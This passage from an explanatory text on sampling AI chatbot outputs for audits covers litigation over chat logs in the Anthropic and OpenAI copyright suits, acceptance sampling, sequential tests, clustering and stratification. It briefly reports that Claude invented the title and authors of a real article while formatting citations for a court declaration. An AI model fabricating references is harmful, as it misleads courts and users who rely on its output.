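That requires logs that keep users and conversations together, which raises privacy problems. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025) set a workable compromise on the logs. Anthropic could replace users' names with codes but had to keep each code linked to that user's prompts and outputs. It also had to keep outputs with their prompts. An output such as "Yes, that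 should be fine" is impossible to judge without its prompt.

### Lost files and deleted chats

The next step is to list the full population, and part of it is usually missing. Suppose an expert draws 400 loans and the seller cannot find the files for 20 of them. She reads the other 380 and finds 120 defective, or 31.6%. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 30% (120 out of 400), if all 20 missing loans were sound, to 35% (140 out of 400), if all 20 were defective. Anyone who reports only 31.6% is assuming that the missing loans resemble the others, which is doubtful if careless lenders also lost more paperwork.

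The same reasoning works for a whole population. If r is the defect rate among the units on the list and w is the share of the population that is missing from it, the true rate lies between

(1 − w) × r  and  (1 − w) × r + w

Suppose 1% of the outputs are missing and an auditor measures a defect rate of 0.3% in the rest. The lower bound on the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.3%, or about 0.3%. The upper bound adds the missing 1%, giving about 1.3%, more than four times the measured rate. The gap between the bounds always equals the missing share, w, and the ordinary margin of error widens the range further.

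Missing 1% of the outputs hardly matters when the defect rate is 35%, as with the loans, but it can matter more than everything else in the audit when defects are rare. If the developer has promised a rate below 0.5% and the measured rate is 0.3%, the true rate could be above the promised limit once more than about 0.2% of the outputs are missing, because all of the missing ones might be defective.

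The worst case, in which every missing output is defective, is usually far too pessimistic, so an auditor can report a milder case beside it. If the missing 1% of outputs have ten times the defect rate of the rest, and the rest have a rate of 0.3%, the overall rate is about 0.33%. The auditor needs some evidence for the factor of ten, and the best evidence is a sample of the missing outputs, if anyone can recover them.

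Deleted chats can make the remaining records understate a defect. This problem came up in the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, in which they say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. At a hearing in January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those chats, in which case the chats OpenAI still had would understate the copying. She declined at first to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymize them. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws called for deletion. The order applied only from then on, so it could not restore chats already deleted.

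OpenAI then proposed a test of whether the deleted chats were different. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), which OpenAI drafted for Wang to sign, called for two random samples of five million rows, each row holding a prompt and its output. One would come from all the rows for a month, and the other would leave out deleted chats and "temporary" ones, which ChatGPT does not keep. OpenAI would search the prompts in both samples for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", then compare the number of hits.

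The idea is sensible, but the design is weak because it compares all chats with the retained ones, when it could compare the deleted chats with the retained ones. Suppose 0.006% of retained rows contain a hit, which is 300 in five million, and deleted rows contain hits twice as often. If one row in ten is deleted, a sample of five million from all rows would contain about 330 hits. Two counts of this size can differ by 48 through chance alone, so a difference of 30 would not be detectable. Comparing five million deleted rows with five million retained ones would give about 600 hits against 300, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

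OpenAI's design would work if about half the rows were deleted ones. But under the draft, the preservation order would end unless the publishers reported a material difference, so a test likely to miss such a difference favored OpenAI.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

In May 2024, the publishers asked OpenAI for chats related to their content. OpenAI (2025) told the district judge in a brief that it could not simply search for them, because it compresses old conversations before storing them and only a little information, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample but disagreed about its size. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers eventually accepted.

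In August 2025, the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations that they had picked using its metadata. This arrangement is unusual but good in principle, because the party with a reason to hide defects does not choose the sample. However, it gives a fair estimate only if the publishers picked at random, and they had their own reasons to prefer some dates to others.

OpenAI spent months decompressing the conversations and removing identifying details. The publishers then asked for all 20 million. OpenAI wanted to run search terms and hand over only the matches. It pointed out that the publishers themselves expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to be relevant, and argued that the rest were other people's private business.

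Wang ruled for the publishers in a second *Order*, dated 7 November 2025. She reasoned that removing identifying details, together with the court's existing limits on who could see the material, protected users well enough. She also noted that Anthropic had been required to produce its entire sample in *Concord*. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to do so, and that Anthropic's sample consisted of single prompts with their outputs, which reveal less than whole conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, affirmed her orders in January 2026.

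OpenAI had a point about privacy, but its search would have been a poor way to measure a rate. ChatGPT can reproduce a paragraph from an article without naming the newspaper, and search terms could easily miss that. If they missed half of 1,200 relevant conversations, the other 600 would be scattered through nearly 20 million that the publishers never saw, and a random check of 100,000 of those would find about three. A better compromise might have been to have a neutral expert run both sides' searches on the full sample and show the lawyers only the matches and a random selection of the rest.

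In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these 88 million logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. A copying rate measured on logs from after the filter would be little help in estimating how much ChatGPT copied before it.

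### Seeds, reserves and replacements

Programs that pick random numbers start from a number called a *seed*. Given the same seed and the same list in the same order, the same program always picks the same items. Once the list is final, the auditor should save a copy, then set the seed and record it with the program's name and version, so that anyone who doubts the draw can rerun it.

Some of the sampled outputs will be unusable, so it helps to draw more than the plan requires. For a sample of 400, the auditor could draw 440 outputs in random order, review the first 400 and keep the other 40 as reserves. The auditor must use the reserves in the order the program drew them, because the sample is no longer random if reviewers can choose among them.

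A reserve can safely replace an item that never belonged to the population, such as a message an employee sent to test the system. If a file belongs to the population but won't open, replacing it brings the number of reviewed items back to 400, but the auditor still has to count the unreadable file as missing in the worst-case bound. The log should therefore give the original item, the reason for replacing it, the replacement, and who approved the change and when.

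The publishers suing OpenAI have alleged that it replaced at least a million of the conversations they had requested with different ones, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026). A million is 5% of the sample, far more than the 0.006% of conversations that the publishers hoped to find. If the allegation is true, the missing million could have contained every relevant conversation or none of them.

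The dispute grew in July 2026, when News Plaintiffs' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asked the court to tell the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs. OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August it answered that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). An agreed log of replacements would at least have settled which conversations changed and why.

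### Twenty responses from the same conversation

A reviewer often has to read the surrounding conversation to judge one response, so judging the other responses in it takes little extra work. But 20 responses from one conversation provide less information than 20 from different conversations, because errors tend to repeat within a conversation. If a chatbot has misunderstood which medicine a user is taking, it will probably keep giving bad advice about it.

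Statisticians call this *clustering* and measure its cost with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses the reviewer judges in each conversation, and ρ (rho) is a measure of how alike responses in the same conversation are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses from different conversations, and 1 if the responses in each conversation are always all defective or all sound. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

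Suppose the auditor reads 100 conversations of 20 responses each and finds that 5% of the 2,000 responses are defective:

| ρ | Design effect | The 2,000 responses are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 point |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,026 | 1.3 points |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 299 | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 4.3 points |

If ρ is 0.3 and the defect rate is 5%, then when one response is defective, another response from the same conversation has about a 34% chance of being defective too. An auditor who ignores this correlation would report a margin of error of one percentage point when the real one is 2.5.

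The auditor can estimate ρ from a small pilot, or mostly avoid the problem by drawing responses at random from the full list. When 2,000 responses come from ten million, few of them will share a conversation. The Center's sample of Grok images had this advantage, assuming it was a simple random draw, even though some users must have made hundreds of images.

Picking conversations at random and judging one random response from each removes the clustering, but it over-represents responses from short conversations. The only response in a one-response conversation is 40 times as likely to be picked as any given response in a conversation of 40. To get a fair defect rate per response, the auditor has to weight each result by the number of responses in its conversation.

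### One million records or 24.5 million

The sampling dispute in *Concord* involved most of these problems. The data covered Claude's prompts and outputs from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024, and the publishers had sued on 18 October 2023. Van Keulen had ordered a sample because searching everything was impractical, but the parties could not agree on its size as she had told them to.

In their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Concord Music Group and Anthropic disagreed over how many records to sample. The publishers proposed 24.5 million and Anthropic proposed one million. The publishers quoted a judge's ruling against Countrywide in a mortgage case to argue that a sample must be big enough to support its conclusions. Anthropic quoted a ruling from another mortgage case, involving Morgan Stanley, to argue that sampling is not guesswork when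 "properly done".

They were closer than the numbers suggest. Both accepted a confidence level of 95% and, at least for the calculation, an assumption that 0.006% of the records were requests for lyrics. They disagreed only about the margin of error, which both sides stated as a *relative* margin, a percentage of the rate itself. With a relative margin of 25%, an estimate of 0.006% could be off by a quarter of that, or 0.0015 points. If R is the relative margin and p the expected rate, the formula for a very large population becomes

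n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / ( p × R² )

In her *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025), Chen, a data scientist at the company, calculated a sample size of 1,024,365 from an expected rate of 0.006% and a relative margin of error of 25%. The publishers' 5% margin gives a sample size of 25.6 million. They asked for slightly less, probably because they corrected for a finite population.

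| | Relative margin | Records | Lyrics requests expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| The court | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| The publishers | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

The last column shows most easily how much precision the money buys. A count of 60 is uncertain by about 15 either way, or 25%, and a count of 300 by about 34, or 11%.

The publishers also made the weak argument that they needed a large sample to catch rare events, such as one of Anthropic's founders asking Claude for the publishers' lyrics. Chen said the dataset held hundreds of millions of records. If it held 300 million, even the publishers' sample would have had only about an 8% chance of including any particular record. Searching the founder's account would be a better way to find out what the founder typed.

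Anthropic had the better argument about how to draw the sample. The publishers wanted every record from a fixed set of days before and after they sued. Chen objected that a few days might include too many weekends or fall around a product update, and that Claude's user base was changing quickly. The days around the lawsuit might also include many of the publishers' own tests. The publishers had produced about 4,659 prompts and outputs from their investigation, while only about 18,000 lyrics requests would be expected in 300 million records. Tests on that scale could noticeably raise the rate if many fell on the chosen days.

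Fixed days are also very large clusters. Suppose the sample took a million records from each of 24 days, and ρ within a day was only 0.00001. The design effect would be about 11, so the 24 million records would give about the same precision as 2.2 million drawn at random from the whole period.

At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted relative margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set the margin at "approximately 11.3%" and the sample at five million records. Van Keulen presents the margin as the reason for the sample size, but she probably started from five million, since 11.3% is an unlikely margin to choose directly.

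Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citations in Chen's declaration, and Claude had invented a title and authors for a real article. In the same order, Van Keulen struck out the affected paragraph, which defended the 25% margin with correct arithmetic, and said the error had hurt the declaration's credibility.

The order requires random selection, with half the sample from before the lawsuit and half from after it. This design is good for comparing the two periods, but combining the halves without weighting them can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose lyrics requests made up 0.012% of records before the suit and 0.004% afterwards. The rate in the combined sample would be 0.008%. But the earlier period lasted 27 days and the later one 156, so if Claude had equal traffic every day, the earlier period would hold only 15% of the records, and the true rate for the six months would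 be about 0.005%.

Weighting each half by its share of the records corrects the estimate but makes it somewhat less precise. If daily traffic and the 0.006% rate were the same in both periods, the relative margin for the whole six months would be about 14% instead of the 11.3% in the order.

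## Setting the sample size and the pass or fail rule

After arranging to draw outputs at random, an auditor has to decide how many to draw and what result counts as a pass. The 400 loans in *Flagstar* were enough to estimate each pool's defect rate to within five percentage points. A hospital that decides every week whether to keep a chatbot online instead needs a rule that turns each sample into a yes or a no.

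Factories use a pass or fail rule called acceptance sampling. An inspector reviews a set number of items from a batch, counts the defects, and accepts the batch if the count is no higher than a limit fixed in advance, called the *acceptance number*, or c.

### Deciding without estimating

The method comes from the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones and made or bought parts for them in huge quantities. Harold Dodge worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories from 1917 to 1958, according to ASQ, a society for quality professionals. He and his colleague Harry Romig wanted a cheap way to keep bad batches out. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) described the result as "a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality".

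Dodge and Romig later published *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), which let an inspector look up a sample size and an acceptance number. In the accompanying text, they pointed out that they used the number of defects in a sample only to choose what to do next, not to estimate the quality of the batch.

The distinction matters in practice. Suppose the hospital reviews 400 of the chatbot's answers and finds four wrong. The estimated defect rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.5%. If the hospital would be happy with a rate of 0.5% and alarmed by 2%, the interval doesn't settle whether to accept the chatbot, because it contains both rates. A rule that accepts up to four defects still gives a decision. That decision will sometimes be wrong, but the hospital can calculate how often before reviewing any answers.

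### Two rates and two risks

To design the rule, the hospital and the chatbot's vendor have to agree on four numbers.

The *acceptable quality level* (AQL), here 0.5%, is a defect rate low enough that the batch should nearly always pass. The *lot tolerance percent defective* (LTPD), here 2%, is a rate high enough that the batch should nearly always fail ("lot" is the factory word for a batch).

*What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the *producer's risk* as the chance of rejecting a batch whose defect rate equals the AQL, and the *consumer's risk* as the chance of accepting one whose rate equals the LTPD. NIST gives typical values from 1% to 20% for both. Dodge and Romig set the consumer's risk at 10%, which they had found the most useful value in practice. A common producer's risk is 5%. For example, the federal agriculture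 rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 43* use plans that accept batches at the AQL about 95% of the time.

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines the AQL as the limit of a satisfactory average over a continuing series of batches, so an individual batch can be worse than the AQL and still pass. People often misread the AQL as a cap on each batch. ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a blog post by the American standards body, makes this mistake when it states that an AQL of 1% allows no more than one defective item in a lot of 100. The 1989 standard also warns that an AQL does not give a contractor the right to supply any defective unit. A hospital that accepts a batch at 0.5% can still insist that the vendor correct every wrong answer the hospital finds.

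### Working out the plan

For a large batch with defect rate p, the chance that a sample of n items contains c defects or fewer is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The formula adds up the chances of finding no defects, one defect and so on up to c.

The hospital starts with its own protection. For each acceptance number, it looks for the smallest sample that passes a 2% batch no more than 10% of the time. Then it checks how often that plan would fail a batch with a rate of 0.5%:

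| Defects allowed | Sample needed | Chance of failing a 0.5% batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 44% |
| 1 | 194 | 25% |
| 2 | 265 | 15% |
| 3 | 333 | 9% |
| 4 | 398 | 5% |

All five plans protect the hospital equally well against a batch with a 2% defect rate. The extra reviews in the larger plans reduce the producer's risk, which is the chance that the vendor has a good batch rejected. Only the last plan gets that risk down to about 5%, and it rounds up to 400 reviews with up to four defects allowed.

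The *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of passing against the true defect rate. Some points on it are shown here, next to a stricter rule that allows no defects in the same 400 answers:

| True defect rate | Passes with up to 4 defects allowed | Passes with none allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 0.25% | 99.6% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 1.8% |
| 1.5% | 28% | 0.2% |
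| 2% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 3% | 0.7% | almost never |

A rule that allows up to four defects in a sample of 400 gives a batch with a true defect rate of 1% a 63% chance of passing. No sample can produce a sharp cutoff at 1%, because some batches with a 0.9% rate will fail by chance and some with a 1.1% rate will pass. A larger sample makes the curve steeper. If the hospital cannot accept a 1% defect rate, it should make 1% the LTPD and do the extra reviews this requires.

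The zero-defect rule is easier to explain to patients than one that allows four wrong answers, but it would fail about 86.5% of batches at a defect rate of 0.5%, which both sides called acceptable. To pass 95% of the time, a vendor would have to get its defect rate down to about 0.013%. If the hospital wants a rate that low, it should set the AQL there. Otherwise it will reject good batches nearly every week, and its staff will probably start to treat a failure as routine.

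Hald (1978) points out in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that the usual approach of fixing the two risks is "not an acceptable solution" unless they depend on the size of the batch, among other things. Batch size hardly affects how precisely a sample measures the defect rate, but it does affect how much harm a wrong decision does. Wrongly accepting a batch with a 2% defect rate lets through 400 bad answers if the batch has 20,000 answers, and 200,000 if it has ten million. A 10% consumer's risk may therefore be sensible for a hospital but reckless for a chatbot with a hundred million users. Review costs don't grow with the batch, so a large operator can afford a much lower risk.

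### Stopping early without cheating

Reviewing all 400 answers can be wasteful. If the first 12 include five defects, the batch has already failed. Dodge and Romig partly solved this with *double sampling*, where the inspector takes a small first sample and takes a second only if the first doesn't clearly pass or fail the batch. They found that this usually cut inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as half. They also noticed that people liked the idea of a second chance.

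During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that allows a decision after every item. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for adding items until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions, with risks of error that the investigator sets beforehand.

In this test, the auditor keeps a running score of how many times more likely the results so far would be if the defect rate were 0.5% than if it were 2%. The score starts at 1. A clean answer multiplies it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and a defect divides it by four. With a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the auditor accepts the batch when the score reaches 9.5 (0.95/0.10) and fails it when the score drops to 1/18 (0.05/0.90).

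| Defects so far | Accept at review number | Fail if the latest defect came by review number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | – |
| 1 | 241 | – |
| 2 | 333 | – |
| 3 | 425 | 86 |
| 4 | 518 | 178 |

A batch passes if its first 149 reviewed answers have no defects. Each defect raises the number of reviews needed to pass by about 92. Two defects are never enough to fail a batch, however early they appear.

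The sequential test averages about 250 reviews when the true rate is 0.5% and about 220 when it is 2%, compared with a fixed 400. The international standards body ISO (2006) states that a sequential plan has the smallest average sample size of all plans with similar statistical properties. The reduction is smaller at a true rate of 1%, where the average is about 350 and roughly three runs in ten go past 400. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore needs to set a cap on the number of reviews before starting, along with a rule for what to do if the test reaches it. The cap changes the two risks slightly, so the auditor needs to recalculate them. The newer ISO standard (2017) provides "curtailment values" for capping the number of reviews.

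All this differs from stopping whenever the result looks good. Suppose the chatbot's true defect rate is exactly 2% and the vendor wants to show that it is lower. After every review, the vendor calculates an ordinary 95% upper limit for the rate, and it stops as soon as the limit falls below 2%. The 95% applies only to a single calculation on a sample of fixed size, which would wrongly put the limit below 2% at most 5% of the time. Because the vendor recalculates after every review, it has many more chances to get a low limit by luck. It wrongly succeeds about 11% of the time within 400 reviews and about 17% of the time within 1,000, and with an unlimited budget it is certain to succeed eventually.

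Wald's test remains reliable even if the auditor checks the score after every answer. If the true rate is 2%, the average score over all possible samples stays at exactly 1, no matter how many answers the auditor reviews. The score cannot be negative, so if it reached 9.5 in more than 1 in 9.5 runs, those runs alone would pull the average above 1. The chance of ever wrongly accepting is therefore at most about 10.5%, close to the intended 10%.

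Wald's test requires increasingly more reviews than the ordinary limit as the vendor keeps checking the results. With no defects, the vendor can stop after 149 reviews under either rule. With one defect, the vendor can stop after 236 reviews under the ordinary limit and 241 under Wald's test. With two defects the numbers are 313 and 333, and with three they are 386 and 425.

An auditor who stops early with Wald's rule can report the decision and its two risks, but should not put an ordinary confidence interval around the observed defect rate. A *confidence sequence* stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. It is a series of intervals, wider than ordinary ones, built so that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate.

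### Changing the rule as evidence builds up

One sample of 400 outputs does not reliably distinguish a chatbot with a 1% defect rate from one with a 0.5% rate, but a series of samples does. Military buyers wrote *switching rules* into their standards to make use of this.

According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the US Army, the Navy and a research group at Columbia University each developed sampling procedures in the 1940s, and the three sets of procedures merged in 1950 into the standard MIL-STD-105A. Civilian bodies later adopted a revised version, which became the American standard Z1.4 in 1971 and the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974.

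The 1989 edition of the military standard starts with *normal* inspection. If two batches fail within five consecutive batches, the inspector switches to *tightened* inspection, which is harder to pass, and returns to normal inspection after five passes in a row. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer has fixed the problem. The inspector can switch from normal to *reduced* inspection, which uses smaller samples, after at least ten passes in a row with few defects in total, provided that production is steady. Reduced inspection ends if a single batch fails.

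These rules add a lot of power to the hospital's plan. A chatbot with a steady defect rate of 1% passes any given week 63% of the time, but it has a 61% chance of failing at least two of its first five weeks. At a defect rate of 0.5%, that chance is only about 2.5%. Suppose tightened inspection allows three defects in 400 instead of four. The 1% chatbot then passes any given week 43% of the time and has only a 1.5% chance of returning to normal inspection after five weeks, compared with 46% for the 0.5% chatbot.

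The hospital should count only the first test of each batch, as the military standard does. If the vendor can ask for a fresh sample after each failure, a batch with a 2% defect rate that has a 10% chance of passing any one test has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

The current international standard for sampling by attributes is the third edition of ISO 2859-1, which replaced the 1999 edition. ISO dates it to January 2026 (*Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, 2026). In April, Vandenbemden, who sits on ASQ's standards committee, wrote as if it had not yet appeared (*Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026). Vandenbemden also reported that ISO's editors had introduced errors into the approved draft, so users should check for corrections. The same article listed the 2003 version of the American standard, Z1.4, as still in force, with a revision planned once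 the ISO text was out.

The main addition in 2026 is *skip-lot* inspection. A producer with a consistently good record can qualify to have some batches skip inspection, and the inspector randomly chooses which batches to check. According to the foreword in ISO's preview, the new edition also no longer prints an operating characteristic curve for each plan, but it includes instructions for calculating one. Anyone who picks a plan from a table now has to calculate its curve to see its risks.

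### What to do with a failed batch

In Dodge and Romig's scheme, when a batch failed, the inspector checked every remaining piece and repaired or replaced the defective ones. This is called *rectifying inspection*, and it comes with a guarantee about the average quality of the pieces after inspection.

If N is the number of items in the batch, the average defect rate after inspection is

P(pass) × p × (N − n) / N

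After inspection, defects remain only in batches that pass, and the ones in the sample have been removed. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives 20,000 answers a week. If 1% are wrong before inspection, about 0.62% are wrong on average afterwards. If 2% are wrong before inspection, only about 0.19% are wrong afterwards, because nine batches in ten fail and get a full check. The average after inspection is highest, also about 0.62%, when about 0.9% of answers are wrong beforehand. This maximum long-run average is called the *average outgoing quality limit*.

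The guarantee holds only if the hospital fully checks every failed batch. If it asks the vendor to do better but releases the failed batches anyway, an incoming defect rate of 2% stays at about 2%. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never miss a defect. If reviewers miss a fifth of them, a batch that arrives with 10% wrong answers will fail, but 2% of its answers will still be wrong after the full check, more than three times the supposed limit.

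The hospital could just about manage this. A failed batch means reviewing another 19,600 answers, which would take one reviewer about 41 working days at a minute each. But the hospital would have to hold the answers back until the check was over, and a chatbot is meant to reply in seconds. Rectifying inspection suits AI work that can wait, such as coding insurance claims or translating manuals. For live conversations, a failed batch can trigger a warning to users or a rollback to an older version, but the check can't guarantee the quality of answers people have already read.

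Rectifying also weakens the case for zero-defect rules. Dodge and Romig gave the example of batches of 1,000 pieces that normally contain 0.45% defects, with an LTPD of 3%. A zero-defect plan needs a sample of only 75, but 29% of these ordinary batches fail and get a full check, so the inspector examines 340 pieces per batch on average. A plan that samples 170 pieces and allows two defects gives the same protection, and the average falls to 205.

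They found that the main benefit came from the cost of full inspection, which gave managers a reason to find the cause of the defects. The average defect rate after inspection rarely exceeded half the limit.

### Where AI differs from a factory

Dodge and Romig wanted each batch to contain pieces made under essentially the same conditions, and the 2026 edition of ISO's standard covers a series of batches that one producer makes with one process. An AI system can stop meeting that condition overnight. Suppose a chatbot's defect rate is 0.2% for the first 20 days of a month, then an update raises it to 2% for the last 10. The rate for the month is 0.8%, so a random sample of 400 from the whole month would pass about 78% of the time. A sample of 400 from only the new version would pass about 10% of the time.

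Each new version should start a new batch and return the system to normal inspection, because the good record belongs to the old version. This removes much of the saving from reduced inspection. If the vendor inspects daily batches and updates every two weeks, each version takes ten days to qualify for reduced inspection, which leaves at most four days of it before the next update.

Clustering doesn't harm the hospital's plan if the auditor draws answers at random from a completed batch, but it makes a test built from related questions less reliable. Suppose a tester writes 40 medical questions and tries each in ten wordings, for 400 tests in all. In the extreme case, the chatbot gets either all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. The tester then has only 40 independent results, and a single bad question produces ten defects and fails the chatbot. A chatbot that gets 2% of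 questions wrong will pass about 45% of the time instead of the planned 10%, and one that gets 0.5% wrong will pass about 82% of the time instead of the planned 95%. Because both risks get worse, changing the acceptance number can't fix the problem, and the tester needs more questions with fewer wordings of each.

Wald's test can have the same problem if the auditor reviews answers in the order the chatbot wrote them. The chatbot might have written the first 149 before anyone asked about a drug it keeps getting wrong. The auditor can solve this by shuffling the whole batch before reviewing it, but that means waiting for the batch to finish.

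Defects in AI outputs also vary more in severity than defects in telephone parts. A chatbot can misplace a comma or recommend a fatal dose. Dodge and Romig allowed inspectors to count different kinds of defect together only if they were about equally serious. The military standard sorts defects into three classes. A *critical* defect could make the product hazardous for people who use or depend on it. A *major* defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less useful, and a *minor* one has little effect on its use. Each class can have its own AQL, and the switching rules apply to each class separately.

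The hospital's limits might look like this:

| Class | Example | Defects allowed in 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A dangerous dose | 0 |
| Major | Wrong advice that is unlikely to injure anyone | 4 |
| Minor | A muddled or badly laid out answer | 13 |

With the limit of 13, a batch passes about 97% of the time if 2% of its answers have minor defects, and about 6% of the time if 5% do. With a combined limit of 17, a batch could pass with 17 dangerous doses and no other defects.

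Separate limits for each class of defect give a good batch more ways to fail. If each of three limits has a 5% producer's risk and the classes are independent, a batch at the acceptable rate in all three fails about 14% of the time. The parties can allow for this by setting a lower producer's risk for each limit.

The zero in the top row offers much less protection than it seems to. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, a sample of 400 will include none of these answers 67% of the time. The hospital should investigate any critical defect it finds, but it needs a much larger sample or a targeted search before it can claim that such defects are rare.

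### A capability score for AI

A recent proposal tries to bring some of this factory practice to AI. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, observe that the international quality standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, asks for correct outputs without providing a practical statistical test. Their method has four steps. A team agrees on a minimum success rate, draws a random sample that reflects the different parts of the population, calculates a 95% confidence interval, and turns the result into a score:

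score = (measured rate − required rate) / (measured rate − lower end of the interval)

They get the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing 1,000 new samples from the original sample, with replacement, and measuring how much the success rate varies. A score below 1 is unacceptable, and a score above 2 is excellent.

The team tried it on a system that estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. The owners wanted acceptable estimates for at least 70% of images. The system's estimates were acceptable for 35 of 42 images, or 83%, with an interval from 71.4% to 92.9%. The score was 1.12, so the team concluded that the company could consider deploying the system, with continued monitoring.

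That conclusion is less certain than it appears from the score. If the system's true success rate were exactly 70%, it would get 35 or more images right 3.8% of the time. For the lower end of a 95% interval to be above 70%, that chance should be at most 2.5%. An exact calculation therefore puts the lower end just below 70% and the score below 1. The bootstrap is an approximation, and with 42 images its error was large enough to change the result.

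The score also adds less information than it seems to. It is above 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the required rate, which the interval already shows. How far it rises above 1 depends on both how good the system is and how much data the team collected. With four times as many images and the same 83% success rate, the margin of error would roughly halve and the score would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2, moving the same system from barely adequate to "excellent". The factory index that inspired the score does not have this problem, because it measures how much individual products vary, and that variation does not shrink as the sample grows.

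The second trial tested a credit card fraud detector, which caught 8,951 of 9,033 frauds, or 99.1%, against a requirement of 98%. With that many frauds, the margin of error should be about 0.2 points, but the published interval extends almost 0.6 points either way. Perhaps the team resampled only part of the data. With the narrower margin, the score would be about 5.6 instead of the reported 1.98.

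Albertini and colleagues then interviewed four AI specialists, who all found the method useful and said they would adopt it. Two of the four had supplied the trial systems, and one of the other two asked whether the score added much when a result was clearly good or bad.

The proposal's first step is its most valuable, because a team that agrees on a required rate before testing can't move it afterwards. But the method doesn't set a sample size or the two risks, which Bell's engineers would have started with. On the oil platform test, the lowest passing result was 35 correct images. A system with a true success rate of 80%, ten percentage points above the required rate, would have reached that only 38% of the time. Calculating an operating characteristic curve first would have shown that 42 images were too few.

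## Dividing the population into strata

The hospital's plan gives all 20,000 answers the same chance of review, even though the hospital may know something about them before anyone reads them. For example, an automatic filter may have scored each answer for danger. *Stratified sampling* uses this knowledge. The auditor divides the population into parts called *strata*, with every unit in exactly one of them, draws a separate random sample from each stratum, and weights its result by the stratum's share of the population. The court in *Concord* ordered a simple version, with half the sampled records from before the lawsuit and half from after it.

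An auditor may use strata to get a more precise overall rate from the same number of reviews, or to get a separate rate for each part of the population. The choice matters because the two aims call for different samples.

### From several samples to one rate

Suppose a chatbot wrote ten million outputs last month, and a classifier (a model that sorts outputs automatically) flagged 1% of them as suspicious. Suppose also that 20% of the flagged outputs are defective, compared with only 0.1% of the rest. The auditor does not know these defect rates yet, but assuming them lets us compare sampling plans.

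The flagged outputs contain 20,000 defects and the unflagged ones contain 9,900, so the true defect rate is 0.299%. An auditor who read only flagged outputs would miss about a third of the defects.

Let W be a stratum's share of the population, n the number of reviews in it and p̂ the defect rate found there. The estimate for the whole population is

estimate = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …

Because the samples are independent, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

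variance = W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

Here p is the true rate in a stratum. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, and 1.96 standard errors give the usual 95% margin. If a stratum has only a few units, the finite-population correction multiplies its term in the variance by (1 − n/N), where N is the number of units in the stratum.

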